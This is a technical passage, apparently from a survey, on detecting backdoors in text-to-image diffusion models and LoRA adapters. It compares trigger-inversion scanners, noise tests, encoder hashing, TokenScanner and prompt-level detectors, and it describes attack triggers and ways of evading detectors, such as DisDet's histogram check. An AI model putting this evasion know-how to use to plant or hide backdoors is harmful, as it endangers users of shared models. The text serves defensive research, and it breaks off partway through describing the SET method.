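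TERD needs both stages. With only the rough estimate, it found 89% of backdoored models but also flagged two thirds of the clean ones. It raised no false alarms when it used only the refinement, but it missed 22% of the backdoored models.

### Measuring the shift by KL divergence

TERD judges the recovered trigger itself instead of the images it produces. It measures how far the shifted noise distribution is from the standard normal by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two probability densities. For a single number with mean μ and variance 1, the logarithm of the ratio at x is

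−(x − μ)²/2 + x²/2 = μx − μ²/2

Under the shifted distribution, x has an average of μ, so

KL = μ² − μ²/2 = μ²/2

A shift of 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.125, and a shift of 2 gives a divergence of 2. If the variance also changes to σ², as in TrojDiff, the divergence is (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)/2.

TERD computes the divergence for every number in the noise, then takes the mean and variance of the results. The table shows a made-up example for a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 numbers.

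| Recovered trigger | Mean divergence | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 everywhere | 0.125 | 0 |
| 2 in an 8 × 8 patch, 0 elsewhere | 0.125 | 0.234 |

A whole-image trigger raises the mean, while a patch raises the variance. For a clean model, the search should end near zero, so both values are low. A defender who has only clean models for comparison flags a suspect model if either value is more than three standard deviations above the clean models' average.

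TERD also uses the recovered trigger to check incoming noise, rejecting any that is more probable under the shifted distribution than under the standard normal. For the patch in the table, this means multiplying each of the 192 noise values by 2 and adding up the results. The sum averages 0 for clean noise and 768 for triggered noise, with a standard deviation of about 28, so a cut-off at 384 makes virtually no errors. The gap between the averages is wide enough that the recovered trigger doesn't have to be exact.

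### How Elijah and TERD compare

Mo and colleagues tested TERD on 100 clean and 120 backdoored models and reported no errors. The check on incoming noise also made no errors on 50,000 samples. In the same experiments, Elijah did far worse than in the paper that introduced it.

| Attack | Elijah's accuracy in its own paper | Elijah as tested by Mo and colleagues | TERD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 100% | Found 52%, flagged 0% of clean models | Found 100%, flagged 0% |
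| TrojDiff | 98% | Found 100%, flagged 100% | Found 100%, flagged 0% |
| VillanDiffusion | 100% | Found 62%, flagged 97% | Found 100%, flagged 0% |

Part of the gap may come from the training examples. Mo and colleagues trained the detectors on five clean models and 50 backdoored ones that all had the same BadDiffusion trigger and target. An and colleagues had used a much more varied set. TERD's features evidently required less variety in the training examples.

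TERD took 11 to 24 minutes to recover a trigger on one A100 graphics card, compared with 30 to 54 hours to train the diffusion model. It made no errors at poisoning rates as low as 2%. It detected fewer backdoors when the attacker made the trigger much fainter, for example a tenth as strong in TrojDiff, but the backdoor then visibly damaged ordinary images.

### Harder triggers

Later work by other researchers is less favourable to both methods. *PureDiffusion* (Truong and Le, 2024) tested ten combinations of trigger and target on small BadDiffusion models. The triggers Elijah recovered produced the target in 50% of attempts on average, compared with 89% for both PureDiffusion's triggers and the attacker's own. Enlarging a stop sign from 14 to 18 pixels reduced the success of Elijah's trigger from 50% to 0%. These rates are rough, because each seems to come from only 16 images.

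PureDiffusion follows the trigger through several denoising steps instead of one. For BadDiffusion, Truong and Le derive how much of the trigger should appear in the network's output at each step:

λ_t = (1 − √(1 − β_t)) · √(1 − a_t) / β_t

where β_t is the amount of noise added at step t. They criticise Elijah's value of 0.5 as unjustified, but their own formula gives 0.50 at step T, where β_t is 0.02 and a_t is almost 0. It hardly changes over the ten steps they used in their experiments. The improvement therefore probably comes from using more steps, not from a better λ. For TrojDiff, 0.5 does seem to be wrong, since Mo and colleagues' analysis gives 0.

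The 2024 experiments measured how well PureDiffusion recovers triggers from models known to be backdoored. They included no clean models, so they did not measure a false alarm rate. Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, add a detection step and claim near-perfect accuracy. They also say that Elijah and TERD work well only with high poisoning rates and simple triggers, which conflicts with TERD's perfect results at a 2% poisoning rate. Mo and colleagues tested TERD on standard triggers such as a grey box and a stop sign, so both findings could be right for the triggers tested.

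The researchers who ran each of these comparisons had also developed the winning method, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. *BackdoorDM* (2025) provides a common benchmark for attacks and defences on diffusion models. It covers three types of attack and five types of target, and uses GPT-4o to judge the results. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) proposes a defence that detects and repairs backdoored models based on how consistent the noise is over time. It cites DADet, a 2025 defence for diffusion models that take an image as input.

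### DisDet: testing the noise without the model

An operator who accepts noise from outside can also test it without examining the model. *DisDet* (Sui, Phan and colleagues, 2024) sorts the numbers in the noise into a 50-bin histogram and computes its KL divergence from the histogram of clean noise. Clean samples also vary by chance, so it flags noise only if its divergence is more than three standard deviations above the average for clean noise. This threshold lets through more than 99.8% of clean samples.

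DisDet's threshold for 32 × 32 images was 0.067. Noise with the TrojDiff trigger averaged 0.183, and noise with the BadDiffusion trigger averaged 0.269. DisDet caught all the triggered noise in both cases. Truong and Le object that DisDet needs a list of candidate triggers, but the published method can score any input noise without one.

DisDet can be evaded because a histogram ignores where each number is in the image. Sui and colleagues trained a trigger whose values, once mixed with noise, have a normal-looking histogram. It scored 0.025, less than the average for clean noise, and passed the test 99.9% of the time. The backdoor still produced the target in at least 80% of attempts. DisDet is therefore a low-compute check for known triggers, but it offers little protection against an attacker who expects it.

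TERD should still detect the disguised trigger if it recovers the trigger accurately, because it analyzes each position separately. In Sui and colleagues' set-up, the noise keeps a variance of 0.36, so the trigger must supply the other 0.64 for the histogram to look normal. By the formula above, the mean divergence would be (0.64 + 0.36 − 1 − ln 0.36)/2 = 0.51, far from the zero expected of a clean model. However, Truong and Le write that a trigger constrained to resemble normal noise can bypass TERD's detection.

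### Why these methods miss triggers in the prompt

When the trigger is a word or a character, the starting noise remains ordinary, so DisDet has nothing to detect. Elijah and TERD examine the denoising network, which Rickrolling leaves clean. Even when the backdoor is in that network, their searches never activate it because they vary the noise but not the prompt.

Truong and Le explicitly exclude attacks on text encoders. Mo and colleagues exclude prompt triggers because they consider such triggers easy to stop by purifying the text encoder or by human inspection. That is too optimistic when the trigger is an ordinary word such as "latte", and purifying the text encoder wouldn't remove a backdoor in the denoising network, such as EvilEdit's.

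## Checking a text encoder or adapter before use

To find out whether a downloaded generator reacts to a hidden word, a defender has to examine the text encoder, the denoising network and any LoRA adapter. The defender can often check the text encoder in seconds, without a search.

### Comparing the encoder with the official copy

Many image generators use CLIP's published text encoder unchanged, so a defender can check a copy by comparing its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, with the hash of the official file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so a match means that nobody has altered the encoder since its publication. The defender needs to get the official hash from the original publisher, because someone who supplies a doctored encoder can also supply a matching hash.

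A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because the supplier may have saved the same weights in another file format, at lower precision, or in one file with the rest of the generator. To check, the defender can load both encoders, convert them to the same precision and subtract one set of weights from the other. If the supplier only repackaged the file, every difference is zero. The defender should also compare the tokenizer's files, because they determine which tokens the encoder receives.

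Replacing the supplied encoder with the official one is even simpler than comparing them. This removes any backdoor that sits only in the encoder, as Rickrolling's does, because the denoising network then receives an embedding of what the user wrote. A Cyrillic о in the prompt may still shift the picture's style a little, as it does in any clean model, but it no longer produces the attacker's target. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, the target, or even whether there was a backdoor.

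Both options require trusting the publisher. A matching hash shows that the encoder came from the publisher, but not that the publisher's training data were free of poisoned samples.

### What the official encoder can't fix

Neither option works well for an encoder fine-tuned for a good reason, such as teaching it medical vocabulary. Its hash will differ from the official one whether or not it has a backdoor, and replacing it with the official encoder loses the fine-tuning. The replacement may also produce worse pictures if the supplier trained the denoising network together with the new encoder.

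Software adds a LoRA adapter's weights to the base model only on loading, so the encoder file on disk can have the correct hash while the running encoder has a backdoor. The defender could ignore the part of the adapter that changes the text encoder, but many adapters change only the denoising network. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *TOKENSCANNER*, tested adapters with seven kinds of backdoor. Two kinds changed only the text encoder, two changed both the text encoder and the denoising network, and three changed only the denoising network. Using an official encoder would not stop those three.

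The same applies to a full generator whose denoising network an attacker has altered, as in EvilEdit. If the supplier claims that network is unchanged, the defender can compare its hash too. But people usually download a modified generator because someone has retrained the denoising network to produce a new style.

Adapters are too common to avoid. Liu and Zhang cite a June 2026 Hugging Face survey of 10,000 image-generation models, in which over 70% were based on LoRA.

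### Why words are harder to reconstruct than patches

Trigger inversion for images changes pixels a little at a time, which isn't possible with tokens. A text model receives each token as a number from its vocabulary list, and neighboring tokens on the list are unrelated, so a small change to the number produces an unrelated token.

The model's first layer looks up a list of numbers for each token, and a search for a trigger can change these numbers gradually. But almost none of the possible lists belong to a real token. In *PICCOLO*, Liu, Shen and colleagues describe a backdoored text classifier whose trigger was the word "immensity". A search found numbers that made the classifier give the attacker's answer for all 20 test sentences, but the closest real word, "lankan", worked on only a quarter of them.

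The defender doesn't know the trigger's length either. With images, the search can start with a large patch and shrink it. A phrase can't shrink gradually, and starting with a long one causes false alarms, because some long phrases will mislead a clean classifier too. Even a single word can be several tokens, as when the model in the example splits "immensity" into "im", "men" and "sity". When Liu and colleagues ran an existing method that searched for three tokens independently, it returned "im", "van" and "duty", which don't form a word and worked 70% of the time.

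The defender also does not know where in the text the trigger must appear to work. Some of the classifiers that Liu and colleagues scanned reacted to the trigger only in one half of the text, so a search that inserts candidates only in the other half would miss it.

### Scanners for text classifiers

Researchers first worked on these problems for text classifiers, such as models that label a film review as positive or negative. *T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021) avoids the search over tokens by training a second network to add words to nonsense sentences until the suspect classifier changes its answer. It keeps the additions that change the answer for most sentences, and flags the classifier if any of them also stands out in the classifier's internal signals. The method needs no clean data, but it assumes a trigger of about one to four words.

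PICCOLO searches over whole words, so it treats the tokens of a word such as "immensity" as a unit. It looks for a few words that probably belong to the trigger, rather than the complete trigger, and then tests whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to them. The defender supplies up to 20 clean sentences for each class. The version that Liu and colleagues tested chose from about 7,000 common words, so a defender would have to extend the list to cover rare names and homoglyphs.

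Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, let the search use mixtures of tokens at first and gradually force it to choose one. Each token j in the vocabulary has an adjustable weight w_j, and its share of the mixture is

α_j = exp(w_j / λ) / Σ_k exp(w_k / λ)

where λ is called the temperature. Suppose that there are three tokens with weights of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 2, their shares are 51%, 31% and 19%. At 0.2, they are 99.3%, 0.7% and almost 0%, so the mixture is practically a single token. A low temperature from the start would make the search get stuck on a wrong word. The method therefore starts high and lowers the temperature only while the mixture still produces the attacker's answer. If it stops doing so, the method raises the temperature again and adds some random noise to the weights. It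 needs about 20 clean samples and, like PICCOLO, tries each class in turn as the possible target.

The figures for these methods depend heavily on who ran the test. Azizi and colleagues reported 98.75% accuracy for T-Miner on 1,100 models. Shen and colleagues measured 50% to 52% on larger classifiers from TrojAI, a US government competition for backdoor scanners. About half of those models had a backdoor, so this is no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues found that T-Miner produced no trigger for 283 of 326 backdoored models whose triggers contained words made of several tokens. Dynamic bound-scaling was 90% to 98% accurate on the TrojAI models and took three to ten minutes per model. PICCOLO's AUROC was around 90% on 3,839 models.

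Shen and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that weakened the classifier's reaction to the trigger. Detection accuracy fell to between 55% and 65%, close to chance, but the trigger then worked only about half the time. With a milder version of the attack, the trigger worked about 80% to 85% of the time, and detection was still 80% to 85% accurate.

None of the three methods can scan an image generator directly, because they all look for words that push a classifier towards a particular class, and a text encoder has no classes. Shen and colleagues suggest training a classifier on top of a suspect pre-trained model and scanning that. When researchers tried this with image encoders in the tests of DECREE, the scanners missed the backdoor unless the target was among the classifier's classes. A 2024 survey of attacks on diffusion models still listed inverting triggers in prompts as an open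 problem. One reason it gave was that attackers can put trigger words before or after the user's text, or in place of part of it.

### TokenScanner: measuring the adapter's response to every token

CLIP's tokenizer has only 49,408 tokens, so TokenScanner, which Liu and Zhang published in September 2026, tries them all. It measures how strongly the adapter reacts to each token, which takes a few matrix multiplications, whereas generating a picture for each one would take days.

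An adapter contains an update ΔW to the weights W of each layer it changes. For a token with embedding h, the adapter changes the layer's output from Wh to (W + ΔW)h, a difference of ΔWh. The size of this difference varies from token to token and should be unusually large for a trigger.

The reason lies in how training builds up the update. Each training prompt that contains the trigger changes ΔW by a small amount that depends on the trigger's embedding. The rest of the prompt varies, but the trigger is always there, so these changes add up. After n such prompts, the update is approximately

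ΔW ≈ −η (Σ_i δ_i) h̄ᵀ

where η is the learning rate, δ_i is the direction in which prompt i pushes the layer's output, and h̄ is the part of the trigger's embedding that stays the same across prompts. The adapter's contribution for another token with embedding h is then

ΔWh ≈ −η (Σ_i δ_i) (h̄ · h)

Only the last factor, h̄ · h, depends on the token being scanned. It is large if the token's embedding resembles the trigger's. Suppose, for example, that embeddings had only two numbers, and that the trigger's was (3, 1), a related word's was (2, 1) and an unrelated word's was (0, 2). Their dot products with the trigger's embedding would be 10, 7 and 2. The trigger gets the strongest response, and closely related words get fairly strong ones.

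TokenScanner inserts every token into four short templates, such as "a photo of" and "a person with", and computes two scores.

- In the denoising network, it looks at the cross-attention layers. Each has one set of weights that helps decide where in the picture a token has an influence (the keys) and another that determines what the token contributes there (the values). The score is the size of the adapter's contribution to the keys multiplied by the size of its contribution to the values. TokenScanner takes the median over all layers and templates.
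- In the text encoder, the score is the distance between the token's embedding with the adapter and without it.

If the adapter changes only one of the two parts, TokenScanner uses only that part's score.

### From token scores to a verdict

An adapter for a new art style also makes some tokens stand out, so TokenScanner has to distinguish normal levels from suspicious ones. For the denoising network, it divides the sum of the five highest token scores by the sum of the 20 highest. If all 20 are equal, the result is 0.25. If the top five add up to 60 and the top 20 to 80, the result is 0.75, which means the adapter reacts mostly to a handful of tokens. For the text encoder, the adapter's score is the highest token score.

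These two numbers have different scales, so TokenScanner converts each into a percentile by comparing it with the scores of benign adapters that change the same parts of the model. It then uses the higher percentile, so an adapter at the 98th percentile for the denoising network and the 40th for the text encoder gets a value of 98. TokenScanner flags the adapter if this value reaches a threshold that about 90% of the benign adapters stay below.

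It also returns candidate triggers, which are the highest-scoring tokens from the part of the model with the higher percentile. The defender can put each candidate into a few prompts and compare the pictures generated with and without the adapter.

The defender needs the adapter's weights, the base model and the set of benign adapters, but no backdoored examples and no guess about the target. By contrast, the detector in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) learns from both benign and poisoned adapters. It uses 20 statistics of each adapter's weights, and it correctly classified all the test adapters for three language models. It doesn't need candidate triggers, but the experiments didn't cover image generators.

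### How well TokenScanner works

Liu and Zhang trained 120 backdoored adapters for each of the seven kinds of backdoor, 840 in total, all for Stable Diffusion 1.5. They compared these with 840 popular adapters from public sharing sites, which they treated as benign. They used another 200 benign adapters as the reference set.

| Attack | What the adapter changes | Trigger | Adapters flagged | Trigger ranked first | Trigger in top five |
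|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MasqLoRA, object as target | Both parts | Adjective | 100% | 74% | 99% |
| MasqLoRA, style as target | Both parts | Adjective | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| PoisonLoRA, common keyword | Denoising network | Common word | 96% | 83% | 98% |
| PoisonLoRA, secret keyword | Denoising network | Rare string | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | Denoising network | Text at the end of the prompt | 80% | 87% | 98% |
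| Rickrolling, two versions | Text encoder | Look-alike character | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Overall, TokenScanner flagged 96.6% of the backdoored adapters and had an AUROC of 96%. Not counting model loading time, a scan took about 0.4 seconds for adapters that changed only the denoising network and 3.4 seconds when the scan included the text encoder. Two run-time detectors found only 60% and 73% of the backdoored adapters, even though Liu and Zhang gave them prompts that contained the real triggers.

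TokenScanner's weak point is its false alarm rate. It wrongly flagged 92 of the 840 public adapters (10.95%). If a site scanned 10,000 adapters, ten of them with a backdoor, it would probably find at least nine of the ten but would also flag about 1,100 harmless ones. A stricter threshold cut the false alarm rate to 5.2% but lowered the detection rate to 84%. A flag therefore justifies testing the candidate triggers, which takes a few minutes per adapter, but not rejecting the adapter outright.

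Some of these false alarms probably come from activation words. Adapter makers often choose a word that users must type to get the new style or character, and this word works much like a trigger. Liu and Zhang observed that such words produce strong responses. If the top candidate is the word that the adapter's description tells people to use, there is little cause for concern, but a common adjective that the description doesn't mention is more suspicious.

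The backdoored adapters came from the researchers and the benign ones from the public, so the scanner might have detected differences in training instead of backdoors. To rule this out, Liu and Zhang trained benign adapters with the same settings as the backdoored ones, for every attack except the PoisonLoRA version that edits the weights of an existing adapter. TokenScanner flagged none of these benign adapters. Liu and Zhang also rejected a simpler score that would have caught all the VillanDiffusion adapters, because it depended on the size of the training set, and VillanDiffusion uses far more training data than a typical public adapter.

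TokenScanner is new, and all these results come from its developers. Their main tests used each attack's default settings, and they report no test against an attack designed to evade TokenScanner. They found that the trigger's rank generally rises with the share of training prompts that contain it, so an attacker who uses the trigger sparingly may be harder to catch.

### Ordinary words, phrases and longer triggers

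TokenScanner found triggers that were ordinary words about as reliably as those that were unusual characters, which no text filter or blocklist can do. An ordinary word is less likely to come first on the list, because related words also score highly. If the trigger is "fashion", "fashionable" may rank just as high. This does little harm in practice. Liu and Zhang report that most of these related tokens also activated the backdoor, so a defender who tests "fashionable" would still see the attacker's target.

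Triggers of several tokens are harder to find because TokenScanner scores one token at a time. Liu and Zhang counted a longer trigger as found if any of its tokens made the list, so the success rates in the table don't show how often a defender would see the complete trigger. They found that most fragments activated the backdoor by themselves, which is another reason to test the candidates.

The scanner can also miss a long trigger altogether. Liu and Zhang tried two other image generators, Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, with four triggers: a Cyrillic о, a Greek ο, the string "sks", and "pass=9071". At a false alarm rate of 10%, TokenScanner detected every backdoored adapter with the first three. It did worse with "pass=9071" because more than 900 related tokens got high scores, so the top five no longer stood out from the top 20. Comparing the top 1,000 with the top 4,000 instead restored the detection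 rate to 100%. A defender wouldn't know beforehand which setting to use, but could run the scan with several of them, though this would produce more false alarms.

Liu and Zhang didn't test the vocabulary scan on a backdoor that reacts only to a complete phrase, not to its parts. Text classifiers can have such backdoors, which were the hardest of three advanced attacks for Shen and colleagues' method, with 87.5% accuracy. They would presumably be hard for TokenScanner too, since no single token would have to produce a strong response. The same may be true of triggers defined by meaning rather than specific words.

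The approach should also work on complete models if the defender has the clean base model, because subtracting the base weights from the suspect weights gives the same kind of update ΔW as an adapter. Liu and Zhang used this subtraction in a version that checks incoming prompts, but they don't report scanning the whole vocabulary for complete models. A defender could still compute how far each token's embedding has moved in a fine-tuned text encoder if its official base model is known. Honest fine-tuning also moves embeddings, so the defender would again need a set of benign examples to judge the result.

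### Backdoors that distort prompts without the trigger

A backdoor in a text encoder can also affect prompts that don't contain the trigger. In the study from February 2026 that found colour pictures in response to requests for black-and-white ones, Chen and Zhu also measured the damage inside the encoder. Their semantic drift score for a prompt x is

SDS(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_bd(x))

where f_clean(x) and f_bd(x) are the embeddings that the clean encoder and the backdoored encoder give for the prompt. A score of 0 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction. The average similarity of 0.98 that Struppek and colleagues measured on ordinary prompts corresponds to a drift of 0.02.

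Chen and Zhu calculated the drift separately for prompts related to the attacker's target and for unrelated ones. None of the prompts contained the trigger.

| Target of the backdoor | Average drift of related prompts, compared with unrelated ones |
|---|---|
| Black-and-white style | 9.4 times as high |
| Blurry style | 3.2 times as high |
| Dog | 1.5 times as high |

Chen and Zhu attribute this to the conflict between the attacker's two training goals, moving triggered prompts and keeping ordinary ones in place. They argue that the target's own embedding hardly moves, while the embeddings around it shift to make room. Their measurements fit this explanation: near the black-and-white target, small changes in a prompt's wording changed the drift more than they did elsewhere, and the drift was concentrated in a few directions. An object such as a dog seems to occupy a more compact region,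 so the damage spreads less.

Similar patterns appeared in two other attacks. One was Nightshade, which poisons a generator's training data, and the other was a backdoor in an image encoder trained without captions, with a lorikeet as the target. In the backdoored encoder, pictures of other birds drifted slightly more than pictures of lorikeets, and both drifted more than unrelated pictures.

Chen and Zhu argue that disabling the trigger doesn't fully repair an encoder, because making the trigger meaningless changes only its own embedding and leaves the neighbouring ones distorted. This is plausible, but their argument is theoretical, and they didn't measure the distortion after such a repair. Loading the official encoder removes both the trigger and the distortion.

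### Whether drift can reveal a backdoor without a clean copy

The drift score compares the suspect encoder with a clean copy of the same encoder, so calculating it requires a clean copy. If the suspect encoder is supposed to be unmodified, comparing its hash with the clean copy's is faster and more reliable. Drift is most useful for checking a fine-tuned encoder when the official version it was built from is available. A defender could calculate the score for prompts on many subjects and styles, then look for a group with large drift that the fine-tuning doesn't explain. In a medical encoder, large drift on medical terms makes sense, but large drift on requests for black-and-white photographs would need an explanation.

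Chen and Zhu didn't test drift as a detector. They compared groups of prompts they had chosen with the target in mind, and they give no threshold or false alarm rate. They fine-tuned a clean encoder for comparison and found little damage, but they evaluated it on general prompts, not on prompts about one style, so it is unclear how often benign fine-tuning causes the same kind of local distortion.

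A defender without a clean copy could look for signs of a backdoor in the suspect encoder. In Chen and Zhu's plots, the clean encoder keeps the embeddings of different styles in separate groups, while the groups overlap in the backdoored one. But styles such as "grayscale" and "monochrome" should lie close together anyway, so a defender needs a clean encoder to know how much overlap is normal.

A separately trained encoder of the same design could stand in. Two training runs generally arrange their embeddings differently, so the defender would first have to rotate one set to match the other as closely as possible. Chen and Zhu did this for the image encoders in the lorikeet experiment, using unrelated pictures to find the rotation. The method might also work for text encoders, but ordinary differences between two training runs could easily be larger than the drift a backdoor causes, especially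 when the target is an object.

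## Spotting triggered prompts from the model's internal signals

An operator who has to run a suspect image generator can use a detector to check each prompt as it arrives, then refuse triggered prompts and answer the rest. Scanning an encoder or an adapter doesn't allow this because it gives only one result for the whole model. With white-box access, the detector can measure what happens inside the text encoder and the denoising network while they process the prompt. The operator doesn't need to know the trigger or the target.

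This approach can catch triggers that are ordinary words, which text filters miss. If "latte" is a trigger, it makes the model produce the attacker's target instead of only adding a cup of coffee to the picture, and to do that it must also change the signals inside the network. The difficulty is finding a change that triggers cause and harmless words don't.

### T2IShield and the attention maps

In 2024, Wang and colleagues described T2IShield as the first method for detecting triggered prompts in text-to-image diffusion models. It uses the cross-attention maps, which differ from word to word in a clean generation. Wang and colleagues found that with a triggered prompt, the maps of all the tokens looked much like the trigger's. They call this the assimilation phenomenon and attribute it to the trigger having to suppress the other words to produce a fixed picture.

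T2IShield averages each token's map over the 50 denoising steps. For a prompt with L tokens, let M_i be the averaged map of token i, and let M̄ be the mean of all L maps. The norm test computes

F = (1/L) Σ_i √[ Σ_x Σ_y (M_i(x, y) − M̄(x, y))² ]

where x and y run over the positions in the map. The square root is the Frobenius norm, which measures how far a token's map is from the mean map. If all the maps are alike, F is small. T2IShield flags the prompt if F is below 2.5.

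As a made-up example, take a prompt with three tokens and a picture with only three regions.

| Token | Clean prompt: left, middle, right | Triggered prompt: left, middle, right |
|---|---|---|
| boat | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| lake | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |
| sky | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |

The mean map is 0.33 in every region for both prompts. F is 0.57 for the clean prompt and 0.08 for the triggered one. Real maps have many more positions, so their F values are larger.

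The norm test reduces all the maps to a single number. T2IShield's covariance test keeps more detail. It turns each map into a list of 20 numbers, s_i, by principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data. It then computes

C = 1/(L − 1) · Σ_i (s_i − s̄)(s_i − s̄)ᵀ

where s̄ is the mean of the lists. Each entry of the matrix C records how two of the 20 numbers vary together from token to token. Ordinary distances don't suit covariance matrices well, so T2IShield takes the logarithm of the matrix. It writes C as UΣUᵀ, where Σ contains the eigenvalues, and replaces each eigenvalue with its logarithm:

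log(C) = U log(Σ) Uᵀ

Linear discriminant analysis, a simple classifier, then finds the direction that best separates clean prompts from triggered ones.

| Test | Attack | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | Rickrolling | 92.5% | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| Norm | VillanDiffusion | 66.1% | 95.8% | 78.0% |
| Covariance | Rickrolling | 96.6% | 85.8% | 90.8% |
| Covariance | VillanDiffusion | 80.2% | 95.0% | 86.9% |

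VillanDiffusion is harder for the norm test to detect because its triggers give the maps a similar shape but not the same strength, so F stays higher. The low precision means many false alarms. Wang and colleagues used equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts overall. If the split was also equal for each attack, the norm test flagged about 49% of the clean prompts in the VillanDiffusion models, and the covariance test about 23%.

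The norm test took 9.4 milliseconds per prompt and the covariance test 11.7 on an RTX 4090 graphics card. Both need the maps from all 50 steps, so they can't flag a prompt until the picture is nearly finished. The service can still withhold the picture, but it has already used the computing time to generate it.

Wang and colleagues developed the tests on 3,000 clean prompts and 3,000 triggered ones with eight triggers. They then evaluated the tests on new prompts with eight other triggers and other targets, so the results don't just reflect memorised triggers. However, the covariance test is trained on labelled triggered prompts. A defender would have to build backdoored models to get such prompts, and hope that the real attack works similarly. When the covariance test was trained only on VillanDiffusion, its F1 on Rickrolling fell from 90.8% to 79.7%. The same change barely affected the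 norm test, whose F1 fell from 95.0% to 94.7%, although Wang and colleagues had also used labelled prompts to choose its threshold.

### Backdoors that change only one object

T2IShield relies on the trigger taking over the whole picture, but Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fine-grained Prompt Screening* that many backdoors change only part of it. In their EvilEdit example, "beautiful cat" produces a zebra but the rest of the prompt still works, so a prompt for a beautiful cat walking among people produces a zebra walking among people. The attention maps for such a prompt look much like those for a clean one.

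In their tests, T2IShield had an F1 score of 88% on Rickrolling and 74% on VillanDiffusion, but only 36% on EvilEdit and 20% on a backdoor that misuses personalisation, a technique for teaching a generator a new object from a few pictures.

Xu and colleagues' method, GrainPS, compares words in pairs, using the keys and values that the cross-attention layers compute from the text embedding. "Beautiful cat" and "cat" have similar keys and values in a clean model, but very different ones in a model with the EvilEdit backdoor.

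GrainPS uses a grammar tool to find the words in the prompt that name objects, and pairs every word with each of them. For each pair, it measures the similarity between the keys and values of the pair and those of the object word alone, averaged over all the cross-attention layers. A low similarity suggests a trigger, but some harmless pairs also get one. For example, a motorcycle store looks quite different from other stores. GrainPS therefore adjusts the score using BERT, a separate language model that the attacker hasn't touched. If the pair is also very different from the object word according to BERT, it is less suspicious. A word counts as a likely trigger if it disturbs several object words, or a single object word right next to it.

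Xu and colleagues set the threshold at −0.29, the average of the lowest 5% of scores from 1,000 clean prompts in a pre-trained model. Using only ten clean prompts gave nearly the same value.

The tests used six backdoored models per attack, each with 300 clean and 300 triggered prompts. GrainPS had an F1 of 97% on Rickrolling, 93% on VillanDiffusion, 88% on the personalisation backdoor and 87% on EvilEdit. These scores are much higher than T2IShield's, but the precision and recall on EvilEdit imply that GrainPS flagged about 17% of the clean prompts.

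A drawback of working with pairs is that a backdoor triggered only by a complete sentence, such as "I like this photo.", may not react to any two of the sentence's words. None of the four attacks in the test had a trigger of this kind.

### NaviT2I: removing one word at a time

*Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces NaviT2I, which replaces one prompt token at a time with padding and measures how much the activations throughout the denoising network change. It skips very common words such as "the", because a backdoor with such a trigger would activate constantly.

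Let c be the prompt and c_k the same prompt without token k. For a layer ℓ with n_ℓ outputs A_ℓ, the change is

δ_ℓ(c, c_k) = (1/n_ℓ) · ‖A_ℓ(c) − A_ℓ(c_k)‖₁

which is the average absolute difference between the outputs. (In convolutional layers, NaviT2I first averages each channel over the whole picture.) Adding up all the layers gives δ(c, c_k). Removing an important word changes a lot in a clean model too, so NaviT2I divides by the distance between the two text embeddings T(c) and T(c_k):

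V_k = δ(c, c_k) / ‖T(c) − T(c_k)‖₂

The prompt's score is the largest V_k divided by the mean of the others, leaving out the top quarter.

Suppose a prompt has six tokens with values of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 6.0. The top quarter contains 1.2 and 6.0, and the mean of the other four is 0.95. The score is 6.0 / 0.95 = 6.3. If the highest value were 1.3 instead of 6.0, the score would be only 1.4.

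NaviT2I uses only the first denoising step. Zhai and colleagues derived a limit on how much the prompt can affect the noise estimate, and this limit shrinks quickly as the image becomes less noisy. They also switched between a triggered and a clean prompt during generation, and the final image matched the prompt from the early steps even when they used the other one for most of the process.

Using one step also saves time. NaviT2I took 1.2 seconds per prompt on an RTX 3090, while T2IShield took 7.4 seconds, including the time to generate the image. The test prompts were captions with about six tokens to remove, so NaviT2I ran the denoising network about seven times. Longer prompts take proportionally longer, and for the longest prompt Stable Diffusion accepts, the check could take about as long as generating an image.

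Zhai and colleagues tested the detection methods on eight versions of five attacks. NaviT2I's AUROC averaged 96.3%, compared with 78.0% for T2IShield's covariance test and 66.2% for its norm test. The norm test was close to chance on EvilEdit, BadT2I and the version of Rickrolling that changes an attribute. NaviT2I's lowest scores were 85.5% on EvilEdit and 89.7% on the version of BadT2I that uses a sentence as the trigger.

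Removing one token can reveal a trigger of several words. Zhai and colleagues explain that an attacker usually requires all the words to be present so that the backdoor doesn't go off by accident. Removing any one of them therefore switches the backdoor off, which causes a large change.

They also tried an adaptive attack whose trigger was a biblical writing style rather than any single word. The backdoor worked only 28.5% of the time and also activated on 16.3% of clean prompts, so they didn't consider it a successful attack. But a later attack, IBA, uses sentence structure as its trigger and sits in the text encoder instead of the denoising network. In an April 2026 test, NaviT2I's AUROC against IBA was 54.9%, barely better than guessing.

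### Scaling the attention scores

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced that test in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*. Their method, SET, disturbs the cross-attention layers and measures how the model reacts.

A cross-attention layer first computes a matrix S with a score for each token in each region of the picture. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses the weights to mix the tokens' values V. SET multiplies the scores by a factor λ beforehand:

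R_λ = softmax(λS) · V

Suppose two tokens have scores of 1 and 0 in some region. Normally, with λ = 1, their weights are 73% and 27%. With λ = 0.2, they are 55% and 45%, and with λ = 7, they are 99.9% and 0.1%. A small λ evens out the tokens' influence, and a large one gives nearly all of it to the highest-scoring token.

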